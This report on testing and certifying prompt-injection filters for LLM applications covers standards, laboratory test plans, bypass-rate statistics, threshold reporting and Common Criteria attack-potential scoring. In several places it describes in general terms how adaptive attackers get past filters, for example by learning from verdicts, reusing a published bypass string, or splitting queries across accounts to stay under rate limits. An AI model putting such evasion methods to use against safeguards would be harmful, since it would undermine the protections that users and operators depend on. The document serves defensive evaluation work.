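The 2026 edition focuses more on limiting the damage after an attack succeeds. *AI Security Moves to Blast Radius Containment* (Blake, 2026) describes this as a change from trying to build models that nobody can fool. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists "excessive agency" third, behind prompt injection and the disclosure of sensitive information. An assistant has excessive agency if, for example, it can send payments when its only job is to summarise pages.

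This is close to David C's advice, and it means that an acceptable bypass rate depends on what the assistant can do.

Meiri (2026), in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, warns that attackers increasingly probe the boundaries of guardrails before attacking. Meiri's employer, Akamai, sells an AI firewall and so has an interest in detecting such probes, but the warning is consistent with the adaptive tests, in which the attacker learned from the filter's responses.

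Guidance that recommends a filter doesn't always recommend testing it this way. Blake reports that Google Cloud's security framework recommends an AI firewall to check inputs and outputs, and Google offers Model Armor for this purpose. Blake also reports that there is limited independent evidence for Google's claim that this layer catches what other controls miss. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks usually succeeded with Model Armor in place, so a company could follow the recommendation and still have little protection from a persistent attacker.

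| Document | Mentions filters? | Treats the filter as a target? | Requires an adaptive test? | Sets a pass mark? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | No | By implication: 15(5) covers inputs that make an AI model err | No | No: 15(1) requires an "appropriate" level of security |
| prEN 18282 (draft) | Not in its clause headings | By implication: 3.2.17 and 10.3 cover model evasion | Unclear: 11.5 covers adversarial testing | Unclear: 11.9 covers acceptance criteria |
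| ETSI EN 304 223 | Yes, as guardrails: 3.1 and 5.2.4-1.1 | By implication: 5.1.2-2 covers attacks on AI systems | No: 5.2.5-1 requires testing but not a method | No |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Clause 7 covers mitigations in general | By implication: it covers evasion of AI systems | No: it gives guidance | No |
| OWASP Top 10 (2026) | Yes, as a way to reduce risks | Yes, on Meiri's reading | No: it is a list of risks | No |

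### Auditing a process and testing a component

A process audit examines how an organisation works, while a component test measures what a particular product does. In a process audit, an auditor might read the threat model, interview the staff who approve changes and check that someone investigated the last security incident.

ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, is a basis for process audits. Its companion, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify those systems. EN 18286 also concerns a company's processes, specifically how it manages quality.

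Process audits also cover test results, but often only confirm that they exist. *Article 15*, guidance from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, includes yes-or-no checks for compliance with the AI Act. One is whether the organisation has "completed and recorded" robustness test reports covering difficult conditions. An organisation could pass this particular check with a report showing that most attacks succeeded.

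Suppose a company sells an AI agent that manages calendars, uses Gemini 2.5 Pro as the protected model and relies on PIGuard as its filter. It hires an auditor to compare its work with ETSI's standard, and presents this evidence:

| Provision | The company's evidence |
|---|---|
| Analyse threats and manage risks (5.1.3-1) | A threat model that includes injected instructions |
| Re-run evaluations on a released model (5.2.3-3) | Its own test of PIGuard on 80 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal |
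| Test the system before release (5.2.5-1 and 5.2.5-2) | A report that none of the 80 attacks succeeded |
| Use independent testers (5.2.5-2.1, recommended) | A contract showing that an outside firm ran the test |
| Log system and user actions (5.4.2-1) | Logs from the test and from ordinary use |
| Withstand adversarial attacks (5.1.2-2) | The filter and the test report |

The company and the audit are invented, but the result matches Nasr and colleagues' fixed test of PIGuard. Their adaptive attack succeeded in 71% of cases, or about 57 of the 80.

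The company could therefore pass the audit with accurate documents and an honest outside tester, even though an adaptive attack would defeat its filter in most test cases. The audit also might not show how many harmless requests the filter disrupts, which was a serious problem with PIGuard in the same experiment.

A good auditor might not accept this evidence. By late 2026, researchers had published enough adaptive attacks for an auditor to argue that a fixed template can't show whether a system "withstands" attack. The company could reply that it tested the system, as the standard requires, and that the standard doesn't mention adaptive tests. Another auditor might accept that answer, so the result could depend on which auditor the company hired.

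### The case for process audits

A component test shows how a filter performs on the day of the test, but attackers keep looking for new bypasses afterwards, so the company needs a way to receive reports, investigate them and release a fix. ETSI requires a published policy for reporting vulnerabilities (5.2.2-4), a tested plan for handling incidents (5.2.2-5) and security updates where possible (5.4.1-1). A laboratory that only counts bypasses wouldn't check for any of these.

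BlackBerry's quick response to the CylancePROTECT bypass shows why a vendor's ability to distribute updates matters. A company with the same weakness but no way to distribute an update could have left its customers exposed for months, even though the two products might have had the same bypass rate in earlier laboratory tests.

An audit can also cover dangers outside the filter. ETSI requires developers and operators to give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs (5.1.2-6). If the calendar agent can read appointments but can't send invitations, an injected instruction can't make it send spam, even if the filter misses it. An agent with few permissions and a mediocre filter could therefore be safer for users than one with far too many permissions and an excellent filter.

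Good process records also make component tests more useful. Developers that supply model components to others must publish cryptographic hashes for them (5.2.4-1.2). A hash is a short code calculated from a file that changes if the file does, so a buyer can use it to check that the filter it received is the one the laboratory tested. The hash wouldn't reveal a change to a threshold or prompt stored elsewhere, so the recommended log of changes to prompts and configuration (5.2.4-3) is also important.

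Another argument for process audits is that a badly chosen pass mark could make filters worse. If a standard required a filter to stop 95% of a published list of attacks, developers could train on the list until their filters passed, without making them much better at stopping other attacks. A laboratory that only ran the list would miss this, but an auditor who looks at how developers choose and update their tests might notice it.

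These are good reasons to audit the company that makes or operates a filter, but a fixed test still isn't good evidence that the filter resists adaptive attacks. An audit standard could address this by requiring an adaptive test and a record of the attacker's access and number of attempts, along with the filter's threshold and false-positive rate. It wouldn't have to set a universal bypass rate. Under such a standard, the calendar agent's auditor would have had to ask for a second test, and the company would have had to explain the 57 successful attacks.

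## From product tests to a certifiable error rate

An auditor who asks for a second test needs a laboratory to run it. Commercial laboratories already compare antivirus products and firewalls, and in March 2026 one of them, SecureIQLab, published a plan for testing "AI firewalls". *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026) names 18 products that the laboratory considered, including Google's Model Armor and Cloudflare's Firewall for AI. NSS Labs, another testing company, announced its own programme for AI protection systems the same month.

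A product test can rank firewalls without estimating how often attacks get through. A certificate needs that estimate, and enough evidence to support it.

### SecureIQLab's test plan

The plan has 32 scenarios:

| Scenarios | Group | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | Input | Direct and indirect injections, card numbers in prompts, floods of requests |
| 9–21 | Output | Leaks of confidential data, harmful text, dangerous database queries, invented citations |
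| 22–24 | Retrieval | Hidden instructions or false information in a company's documents |
| 25–32 | False positives | Security training material, order numbers that resemble passwords, long contracts |

Only five of the 24 attack scenarios are explicitly about prompt injection. Some of the others, such as the one that checks whether the product limits a flood of requests, have little to do with a filter's verdict, so a product could score well overall with a mediocre filter. Scenario 3 covers disguised and translated injections, but no scenario in the plan has the tester add text to an input that the product already blocks.

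The eight false-positive scenarios are well chosen. In one, a user quotes a malicious text and asks for an analysis. In another, a user asks for a summary of a very long document. A filter that reacts to individual words or to length would wrongly block these requests.

The laboratory installs each product with the vendor's recommended default settings, adds no custom rules, and discloses any exceptions. This prevents vendors from tuning their products for the test. But the plan doesn't require the laboratory to publish the threshold those defaults use, so a customer who changes a setting may not know how much their configuration differs from the one tested.

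Automated scripts run predefined attacks, human testers try more creative ones, and the laboratory runs each test case several times. The plan doesn't specify the number of attacks per scenario, the number of runs per attack, or how many hours or attempts the human testers get. It also doesn't mention confidence intervals.

In a separate announcement, SecureIQLab (2026) described AI agents that generate and adapt its test scenarios in real time. That doesn't sound like a set of predefined cases, so the method is less clear. If the agents do revise their attacks, it is essential to know how many attempts they made against each product.

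Vendors get two weeks to dispute their preliminary results with evidence, and the laboratory makes the final decision. It retests a product only if it confirms a configuration error, and it applies any scoring change to every vendor. The laboratory pays for the test, but vendors can buy the right to use the results in their marketing. They are more likely to buy that right when their results are good, which gives the laboratory a mild incentive to design tests that many products do well in.

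The laboratory designed the test to comply with version 1.3 of a standard from the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), whose members include security vendors and testing laboratories. An earlier version, *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2019), requires testers to notify vendors in advance and sets rules for fair treatment and disclosure. It also states that the standard doesn't assure the accuracy of test results. AMTSO compliance is therefore similar to passing a good process audit. A compliant test could still use too few attacks to support a claim about the filter's bypass rate.

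AMTSO's *SecureIQLab AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026), the public listing for this test, gives 20 July 2026 as the publication date. As of early October, no results appear to be public. The test number to search for is TP193, as shown in the listing. The plan's signed attestation instead uses TP158, which SecureIQLab (2026) gives as the number of its earlier cloud firewall test.

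SecureIQLab has published related results in *Cloud WAAP Solutions Near Ceiling on Legacy Attacks*, which covers 12 web application firewalls and includes a prompt injection test. Nine products scored 100% on that test, and the lowest score was 35%. These results don't count towards a product's overall security score, so a buyer would have to look for them separately. The nine perfect scores also can't show which of those products would best withstand harder attacks.

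### What the score leaves out

For each attack, the AI firewall plan awards 100% if the product blocks and logs it, 75% if it only blocks it, 25% if it only logs it, and 0% if it does neither. If a product blocks and logs 80 of 100 attacks, only logs 10, and misses 10 completely, it scores 80 + (10 × 0.25) = 82.5%, although 20 attacks get through.

Other products could get the same score with very different bypass rates:

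| Product | Blocked and logged | Only blocked | Only logged | Neither | Score | Got through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 82.5% | 20 |
| B | 30 | 70 | 0 | 0 | 82.5% | 0 |
| C | 77 | 0 | 22 | 1 | 82.5% | 23 |
| D | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 75% | 0 |

Product D stops every attack but scores lower than product A. SecureIQLab (2026) defends the penalty for silent blocking because a security team can't investigate an attack it never hears about. That is a good reason to value logging, and the combined score may be useful to a company choosing a product. But a certifier can't calculate a bypass rate from that score, so the laboratory would have to publish the four counts.

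The plan also weights results by risk and by relevance to businesses, but does not list the weights. Averaging across scenarios can hide a weakness that attackers would look for. In the laboratory's earlier test of 12 cloud firewalls, the average score was 66.7% for security overall but 48.7% against attacks that used advanced evasion techniques.

None of the four outcomes covers an attack that the filter allows but the protected model refuses. AMTSO's *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026), a draft published for review in June, tells testers to record such refusals separately and not credit them to the product. It also says that a test case should normally count only if the attack works with the product switched off. Ideally, the tester checks this before and after the test, because the protected model may change in between.

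The draft gives a product credit for stopping an attack at any stage. If an AI firewall misses the hidden instruction on a web page but blocks the resulting payment, the product has protected the user. This scoring makes sense for someone buying the whole product, but a certificate for the filter alone would have to count the missed instruction as a bypass.

### How much a perfect result proves

Suppose a laboratory sends 300 web pages with injected instructions through the browser's filter, and the filter blocks them all. The measured bypass rate is zero, but the true rate could be higher. If the true rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no bypass in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

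(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

If the filter never fails, the upper limit on its error rate is about 1% after 300 trials and about 0.1% after 3,000. Each tenfold reduction in that limit therefore requires about ten times as many attacks.

A filter can still be certified if testing finds a few bypasses, but the laboratory must run more trials. To support a claim of a bypass rate below 1%, it needs 299 trials if it finds no bypass, 473 if it finds one, and 628 if it finds two.

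A rule that allows no bypasses in 300 trials would also reject many good filters. A filter with a true bypass rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, would pass only 22% of the time. A filter with a true rate of 1% would pass about 5% of the time, but a developer who could submit it for ten fresh tests would have about a 40% chance of getting at least one pass. A certification scheme therefore needs to limit retests and disclose failed ones. SecureIQLab's rule of retesting only after a configuration error is a sensible start.

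The same arithmetic applies to false positives. In the web application firewall test, four of the 12 products blocked none of the 1,452 ordinary harmless requests, so the upper limit on their false-positive rate on such traffic is about 0.2%. The worst product blocked 275, or 18.9%. The laboratory separately scored 35 harmless requests to language models. A product that blocked none of these could still have a false-positive rate of 8% on them.

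Repeating an attack adds less evidence than testing a new one. If a laboratory runs 30 attacks ten times each, it gets 300 results. But if the filter always gives the same verdict on the same text, the laboratory has tested only 30 attacks, and a perfect result would support an upper limit of 9.5% on the error rate, not 1%.

Repeated runs are still useful when the filter or the protected model behaves somewhat randomly. An attack that succeeds in one run out of ten is a serious problem if the attacker can send it ten times. AMTSO advises testers to report how outcomes varied across runs instead of giving a single pass or fail. For a certificate, a cautious rule would count an attack as a bypass if any of its runs succeeded.

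### Attackers can try again

If a filter's bypass rate is 1%, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 1 − 0.99^100 = 63% chance of at least one success. To keep that chance below 5%, the bypass rate would have to be about 0.05%. The laboratory would need around 5,800 trials without a bypass to support a claim that the rate is that low.

This calculation assumes that the attacker's attempts resemble the laboratory's trials and are independent of one another. An adaptive attacker breaks both assumptions by learning from each response, and can reuse any text that works. If only one of the laboratory's 300 attacks gets through, an attacker who discovers it will send it every time, with a success rate close to 100%.

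More trials of the same kind can't solve this. Three thousand attacks from a fixed collection would give a precise estimate for that collection, but PIGuard's results showed that such an estimate can reveal little about adaptive attacks.

The laboratory can apply the statistics better by treating a whole attack campaign as one trial. It could choose 300 tasks, such as getting the browser assistant to recommend a certain shop, and allow an adaptive attacker 500 attempts at each. If the attacker failed at all 300, the laboratory could claim with 95% confidence that this attacker, with this budget, would succeed at fewer than about 1% of similar tasks. The tasks would have to be different enough to count as independent, and the attacker would have to start each one without anything it had learned from the others.

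This requires a lot of testing, since 300 tasks with 500 attempts each could take 150,000 attempts in total. The result would also apply only to that attacker, and no confidence interval accounts for a better search method or a more skilled person.

Adaptive testing is practical for conventional firewalls, at least for a vendor with access to its own product. Cloudflare's *We tested our own WAF with frontier AI models* (2026) describes a tester that changed each request depending on what the company's web application firewall had blocked or let through. Cloudflare used it to try six types of attack in an authorised test environment and found gaps it considered worth fixing. An outside laboratory could use the same approach on a language-model filter if the vendor allowed enough queries.

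### How many alerts are real

A buyer also needs to know how many of the filter's alerts will be genuine. This depends on how common attacks are in the buyer's traffic. If *m* is the share of messages that are malicious, *d* is the share of malicious messages the filter catches, and *f* is its false-positive rate, then:

share of alerts that are real = *dm* / (*dm* + *f*(1 − *m*))

If one message in 10,000 is malicious, as in the earlier browser-assistant example, a filter that catches 95% of attacks with a 1% false-positive rate would raise 10,094 alerts per million messages. Only 95 of those alerts, or 0.9%, would be real attacks.

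Better detection would barely help, because even if the filter caught every attack, only 1% of its alerts would be real. For half the alerts to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%, or one false alarm in every 10,500 harmless messages. To support that figure, the laboratory would have to test about 31,500 harmless messages without a false alarm, compared with the 1,452 in SecureIQLab's firewall test.

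About half of the same filter's alerts (49%) would be real if attacks were more common, at one malicious message in 100. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) reports that detections of longer malicious payloads approached 1% of observed prompts in May 2026, after rising roughly fivefold since March.

These are detections by a security vendor, not confirmed attacks. A detector with a 1% false-positive rate would flag about 1% of prompts even if none were malicious, so we can't use the figure to estimate how common attacks are without knowing the detector's error rates. A public chatbot and an internal payroll assistant probably also face very different numbers of attacks.

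A certificate can include a filter's detection rate and false-positive rate, both measured at the same operating point. Buyers can combine these with an estimate of how common injected instructions are in their own traffic to work out what share of alerts will be real. That share varies with the traffic, so a certificate can't include one figure that holds for every buyer.

### Thresholds and test data

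Even accurate measurements can mislead if the evaluator chooses a different threshold for each test set. Suppose a filter works best with a threshold of 0.5 on emails and 0.2 on web pages. An evaluator who reports the best result for each is using two thresholds, but the browser's maker may be able to use only one.

Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *Gate AI*, identify this and undisclosed operating points as common weaknesses in published tests of injection filters. They try to avoid both when evaluating their own company's filter on 12,111 samples from 16 public benchmarks. They applied one threshold to all the samples, chosen to give the best F1 score while keeping the false-positive rate at or below 1%. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of alerts that are real.

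They also report a second threshold, which gives the best F1 score without that limit:

| Threshold | Attacks missed | Harmless samples blocked | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited to 1% false positives | 4.6% | 1.0% | 99.6% | 97.4% |
| Best F1 | 1.1% | 4.2% | 98.5% | 98.7% |

The second threshold has the better F1 score but blocks four times as many harmless samples. A developer who published only F1 could advertise the improvement without disclosing the increase in false positives.

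The precision figures depend heavily on the share of samples that are attacks, which Goehausen and Sousa's results imply was about 73%. If only one message in 10,000 were an attack, the same filter at the first threshold would have a precision of about 1% instead of 99.6%, so about 99 of every 100 alerts would be false. This would happen even with the 1% limit on false alarms, which they chose because, they say, users start to ignore or bypass a filter that raises more.

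Goehausen and Sousa's results also show how much a separate threshold for each benchmark can help. On BIPIA, a set of 125 samples of indirect injections, the filter's F1 score was 80.2% at the common threshold. When they chose a threshold for BIPIA alone, to match a competitor's false-positive rate, the same filter scored 91.9%. They acknowledge that choosing a threshold on the same samples used for scoring slightly overstates performance.

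Their main comparison table favors their own filter, though. It includes a result at a matched false-positive rate only where the new threshold improves their filter's score, except in the comparison with one rival, Lakera Guard. The notes to the table disclose this rule, but a reader who looked only at the numbers wouldn't know that unfavorable adjustments had been left out.

Missing data on competing filters made fair comparisons difficult. Goehausen and Sousa collected published results for other filters, which included the false-positive rate less often than any other measure they collected. They had no false-positive rate for Lakera Guard on three sets of attacks, so they compared it with their own filter at a 1% false-positive rate, without knowing whether Lakera's threshold was stricter or looser.

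A published false-positive rate can also mislead if the test conditions are unclear. Lakera advertises rates as low as 0.1% to 0.2%. According to Goehausen and Sousa, these come from an internal benchmark, with settings tuned for each customer. Outside measurements that they cite imply rates of 12.4% and 17.4% on two public collections of harmless prompts. Both sets of figures could be accurate, since one of the public collections, NotInject, was designed to provoke false alarms. A buyer who hasn't had the product tuned would want to know which figures are closer to the rate at default settings.

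### Near-duplicate test items

A filter can do well on a test because it has already learned from almost identical examples. Suppose two injected instructions differ only in the name of the shop they promote. If one is in the training data and the other is in the test, blocking the second is weak evidence that the filter can recognise a new attack. Near-copies within the test also inflate the sample size, because 300 attacks that include 200 near-copies amount to far fewer than 300 independent trials.

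Goehausen and Sousa used cross-validation, which splits the samples into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, then repeats this until each part has served as the test. An ordinary split can put near-copies on both sides. To look for this, they broke each text into overlapping five-character fragments and compared the sets of fragments:

similarity of texts *A* and *B* = fragments in both / fragments in either

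They then ran a second set of tests, keeping texts with a similarity of about 0.8 or more in the same part of the split. They used these tests only as a check and took their headline results from the ordinary split. A certifier should use the stricter split for the headline figure.

This method detects only copied wording. Goehausen and Sousa point out that a translation or thorough paraphrase of an attack may share few fragments with the original. They also think that the language models underlying their own filter and its competitors were almost certainly trained on many public attack collections, and no way of splitting the samples afterwards can undo that.

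A harder test leaves one entire benchmark out of training and uses it only for testing. When Goehausen and Sousa did this, performance was well below the average on one benchmark whose prompts rely on role play. A new style of attack could cause a similar drop once a filter is deployed. For certification, the laboratory should also write new attacks after the developer has submitted the filter.

The evaluation has two other limits that a certificate would have to address. Goehausen and Sousa left adaptive attackers for future work, and they warn that the deployed filter was also trained on internal data, so its results may differ from the paper's. Their disclosures are better than most, but they chose the data, the comparisons and the presentation for a product their company sells. An outside laboratory could also use a single threshold, but test the filter that customers receive and choose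 the attacks itself.

### What a test certificate should state

AMTSO already asks testers to document the AI agent and its model, the security product's version and settings, the tools available to the agent, and known differences from real use. A certificate for the browser's filter would also need the sample sizes, the error limits and the attacker's budget. It might contain these fields, with invented entries:

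| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Product | Filter version 3.2, its file hash, its policy text, and the software that extracts and splits pages |
| Operating point | Default threshold of 0.5 in every test |
| Protected model | Name, version, sampling settings, and the tools the assistant can use |
| Definition of an attack | Page text that tells the assistant to do something the user didn't request; two reviewers labelled each page |
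| Fixed attacks | 628 new attacks, with near-duplicates counted once; all worked with the filter off |
| Repeats | Five runs per attack; one success counts as a bypass |
| Bypasses, fixed attacks | 2 of 628, or 0.3%; 95% upper limit 1.0% |
| Bypasses, adaptive attacks | 34 of 100 tasks, with up to 500 attempts each; the attackers saw verdicts but not scores |
| False positives | 31 of 20,000 ordinary web pages, or 0.16%; 95% upper limit 0.21% |
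| Refusals | The protected model refused 1 of the 2 fixed attacks that got past the filter; both count as bypasses |
| Not tested | Images, audio, and pages over 50,000 words |
| Previous submissions | Version 3.1 failed in May |
| Laboratory and funding | Name, accreditation, who paid for the test, and any fees for using the result in advertising |
| Test dates | 3–28 August |

The browser's maker could use these entries to estimate how the filter would perform in practice. If one page in 10,000 contained an attack similar to the fixed attacks, about 6% of the pages the filter blocked would contain real attacks. If the maker expected determined attackers, the 34 successes in 100 tasks would matter much more than the two bypasses by fixed attacks.

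Developers would have the same incentive to skip the adaptive test as they do under ETSI's standard, so the scheme would have to require the test of every developer, with the same number of attempts and the same access to the filter.

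## Rating how much effort a bypass takes

In the invented certificate, attackers succeeded at 34 of 100 tasks with up to 500 attempts each, but a buyer can't tell what kind of attacker could do the same. A bypass that takes specialists six months should worry the browser's maker less than one that takes a student an afternoon. Common Criteria evaluators measure this difference with attack potential, a score for the time, skill, knowledge, access and equipment that an attack needs.

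### How evaluators score an attack

Vulnerability analysis is the part of a Common Criteria evaluation in which the evaluators attack the product. Its requirements form a five-level family called AVA_VAN. The scoring rules are in Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022). Its core text has the same content as the international standard ISO/IEC 18045:2022, according to Common Criteria's *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)* (2025).

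The evaluators collect possible weaknesses from public sources and the developer's documents, work out how an attacker might use each one, and try the plausible attacks. They add up points for five factors:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 for up to a day, 1 for up to a week, 2 for up to a fortnight, 4 for up to a month; then 3 more for each of the next three months and 2 more for each of the two after that, reaching 17 at six months; 19 for anything longer |
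| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several kinds of bespoke 9 |

A proficient attacker knows how this type of product behaves, while an expert also understands the underlying algorithms and the techniques for devising new attacks. Restricted information is what the developer shares under a non-disclosure agreement, and critical information is what only a few people know.

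The window of opportunity is the access to the product that the attack requires. Evaluators rate it as easy if the attacker needs less than a day of access and fewer than ten copies, moderate if the attacker needs less than a month and fewer than 100 copies, and difficult beyond that. If the attacker can't get enough access, evaluators treat the attack as impossible.

The lowest-scoring attack that succeeds determines which levels the product can pass:

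| Points | Attack potential needed | Levels the product can pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.1 and 2 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.1 to 3 |
| 20–24 | High | AVA_VAN.1 to 4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | All five |

One successful attack can fail a product. If a developer claims AVA_VAN.5 and an attack rated at 21 points succeeds, the product fails, although it could have passed AVA_VAN.4.

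The level also affects how widely evaluators search for flaws. Under the methodology, evaluators at AVA_VAN.1 and 2 should know about flaws reported in security bulletins and mailing lists, but needn't know about those described only in conference papers or university theses. Much of the evidence about bypassing language-model filters comes from research papers, so an evaluation at these levels might leave out the adaptive attacks that defeat most filters. Evaluators also needn't test attacks they judge to be beyond the claimed level, as the Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022) explains.

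### A downloadable filter and a hosted one

Suppose anyone can download the browser's filter, including its weights. A proficient attacker runs a private copy on an ordinary computer, tries as many additions as needed, and finds a working one within a day. The attack scores 3 points for expertise and 0 for everything else, so the filter fails at every level.

To pass even AVA_VAN.1, the filter would have to resist a proficient attacker with ordinary equipment for more than a month, or an expert for more than two weeks. The developer can't gain points through secrecy or limited access, because the attacker already has full information and access.

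Suppose the browser's maker runs the filter on its own servers and keeps the weights secret. The maker also suspends any account that sends more than 500 unusual queries a day. If the attacker needs 20,000 queries to find an addition that gets past the filter, the search takes 40 days with one account, or four days with ten accounts that the maker doesn't link to each other.

| Factor | Downloaded | Hosted, one account | Hosted, ten accounts |
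|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| Expertise | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **3** | **20** | **8** |
| Levels this attack leaves open | None | AVA_VAN.1 to 4 | None |

The window of opportunity accounts for 10 of the 17 points between the downloaded filter and the hosted filter when the attacker has a single account. The other 7 come from elapsed time, which is longer only because of the query limit. If the attacker can open ten accounts, the hosted filter fails at every level again. A laboratory that evaluates a hosted filter therefore has to test how well the operator detects linked accounts, even though this has nothing to do with the language model.

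The secret weights add no points to these totals because the attack doesn't use them. Keeping them secret still matters because it forces the attacker to search within the query limit. If an attacker obtained weights that only a few people could access, the knowledge factor would add 11 points. With 3 for expertise and 1 for brief access to the service, the total would be 15. Because this is lower than 20, the evaluators would also have to consider this route, and the filter could pass only the first three levels.

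A limit on attempts helps only if the attacker needs many more attempts than the limit allows. Common Criteria gives the example of a terminal that accepts a four-digit number and allows 60 guesses an hour. There are 5,026 permitted numbers, so guessing the right one takes about 42 hours on average. A layman could do this with ordinary equipment, and its evaluation methodology gives the attack 1 point.

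The operator might also retrain the filter every week and argue that an attack that takes 40 days can never finish. The methodology allows a similar argument for a secret key that changes weekly when the attack takes two weeks. A new key makes the attacker start again, but a retrained filter may share most of its weaknesses with the old one. The evaluators would first have to check whether text that nearly bypassed last week's filter makes this week's filter easier to bypass.

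### Finding an attack and repeating it

The 20 points for the hosted filter describe the first attacker's effort. If the addition works on many pages, that attacker can post it online, and anyone can then paste it into a web page in a minute. The general methodology combines the effort of finding an attack and of using it into one score, so the total doesn't show that anyone who reuses the attack needs almost no effort.

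Smart-card evaluators score the effort of devising an attack separately from the effort of repeating it. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, calls these stages identification and exploitation in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a draft for the EU's Common Criteria scheme. Identification includes showing that the attack works. For exploitation, evaluators assume that a different attacker repeats the attack on another card, using step-by-step instructions from the first. ENISA explains that people who rely on smart-card certificates need to know how much effort an attack would take once someone has published a script.

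Thiebeauld (2015) scores an attack that extracts an encryption key from a secure chip by statistical analysis. Here it is beside the single-account attack on the hosted filter, scored with the smart-card table:

| Factor | Chip: finding | Chip: repeating | Filter: finding | Filter: repeating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 3 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Expertise | 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Knowledge of the product | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
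| Copies of the product | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **17** | **9** | **8** | **0** |

An attacker still needs up to a day, some skill and specialised equipment for each new chip. Repeating the filter attack scores no points, under a rule that ENISA applies to master keys. If the first attacker extracts a secret that every card shares, the attack instructions already contain it, and nobody has to extract it again. An addition that gets past the filter on any page can be reused in the same way.

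The chip's total of 26 falls in the smart-card band for resistance to attackers with moderate potential. The filter's total of 8 is well below 16, the minimum for any rating. The same attack on the filter scored higher, at 20, in the general table, partly because the smart-card table replaces the window of opportunity with the number of cards the attacker needs. One account counts as one card, however long the attacker must use it.

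Neither table suits a hosted filter, but the scheme has a closer model in ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023), which scores finding an attack separately from repeating it and also scores the window of opportunity. However, it adds the finding and repeating scores together, as the smart-card method does. A filter certificate should show both scores, because an attack that scores 10 for finding and 10 for repeating is a much smaller threat to the public than one that scores 20 for finding and 0 for repeating.

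Scoring repetition at zero is a worst-case assumption. ENISA acknowledges that competing criminals may not share their methods. Someone who finds a bypass for the browser's filter also has a reason to keep it secret, because the developer can block a published string. But that person could still place the string on thousands of pages without telling anyone how it works.

### When software supplies the skill

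Expertise is the other factor that fits filters poorly. Suppose an expert spends three weeks writing a program that searches for additions. The attack scores 6 points for expertise and 4 for time, just enough for the filter to pass AVA_VAN.2. If the expert then publishes the program and a proficient attacker uses it to bypass the filter within a day, the score drops from 10 to 3 and the filter fails at every level.

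The methodology partly accounts for this. It notes that people sometimes create and freely distribute attack tools that take little expertise to use, and it tells evaluators to choose the combination that takes less effort when one factor can substitute for another. ENISA defines a proficient attacker as someone who can follow an available procedure and adjust its settings, and an expert as someone who can devise or adapt one. By these definitions, publishing a search program lets a proficient attacker carry out an attack that would otherwise require an expert.

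AI models can also adapt the procedure. In Nasr and colleagues' adaptive tests, for example, a language model wrote the revisions. If an attacker can get the same result by describing the goal to a widely available AI model, the evaluators should probably score expertise as 0.

They would then have to decide how to score the AI model as equipment. Bespoke equipment includes tools whose distribution is controlled, so a model offered only to selected customers might earn 7 points. Once anyone can subscribe to the model, it becomes standard equipment and earns 0. Another company's decision to release its model publicly could therefore lower the filter's rating by 7 points.

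Computing power is less likely to add points. ENISA classifies equipment that costs up to €10,000 as standard and lists a high-end graphics card in that category. Hundreds of computers would count as specialised equipment, but many searches for additions to a short text would need much less.

According to the methodology, its values aren't mathematically proven and may need adjusting for a particular technology. Smart cards have had their own table for years. One reason, according to slides by the evaluation laboratory CESTI LETI, is that powerful attacks on them aren't necessarily costly. The same reason applies to filters, but a table for them would need data on how much effort attacks take.

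### What a filter evaluation could report

Laboratories could collect that data by recording how an attacker's success grows with effort. For an attacker who gets up to *b* attempts at each task:

success at *b* = tasks bypassed within *b* attempts / all tasks tried

Plotting this for increasing values of *b* gives an effort curve. Suppose two filters both fail on 34 of 100 tasks within 500 attempts:

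| Attempts allowed per task | Filter A: tasks bypassed | Filter B: tasks bypassed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 12 |
| 10 | 4 | 27 |
| 100 | 15 | 33 |
| 500 | 34 | 34 |

If the operator can reliably stop an attacker after ten attempts, filter A lets through 4 of the 100 tasks and filter B lets through 27. If the attacker is patient, B may be the better choice, because its curve has almost levelled off, whereas A's is still rising at 500 attempts and would probably go higher with more. The evaluators can't calculate how much higher from these figures, so they shouldn't extend the curve beyond the attempts they made.

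An average number of attempts would be a poor substitute for the curve, because it would leave out the 66 tasks at which the attacker failed and describe only the easy ones. If a filter stopped the slowest attacks from succeeding but did not delay the others, the average would fall and the filter would look weaker.

Attempts are comparable only if the attackers have the same access to verdicts, scores and weights. The report should therefore state:

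- what the attackers could see, and whether they had the weights
- the limit on attempts per task and per account
- the hours of human work, the computing time and the cost
- the attackers' experience, and any search programs or AI models they used

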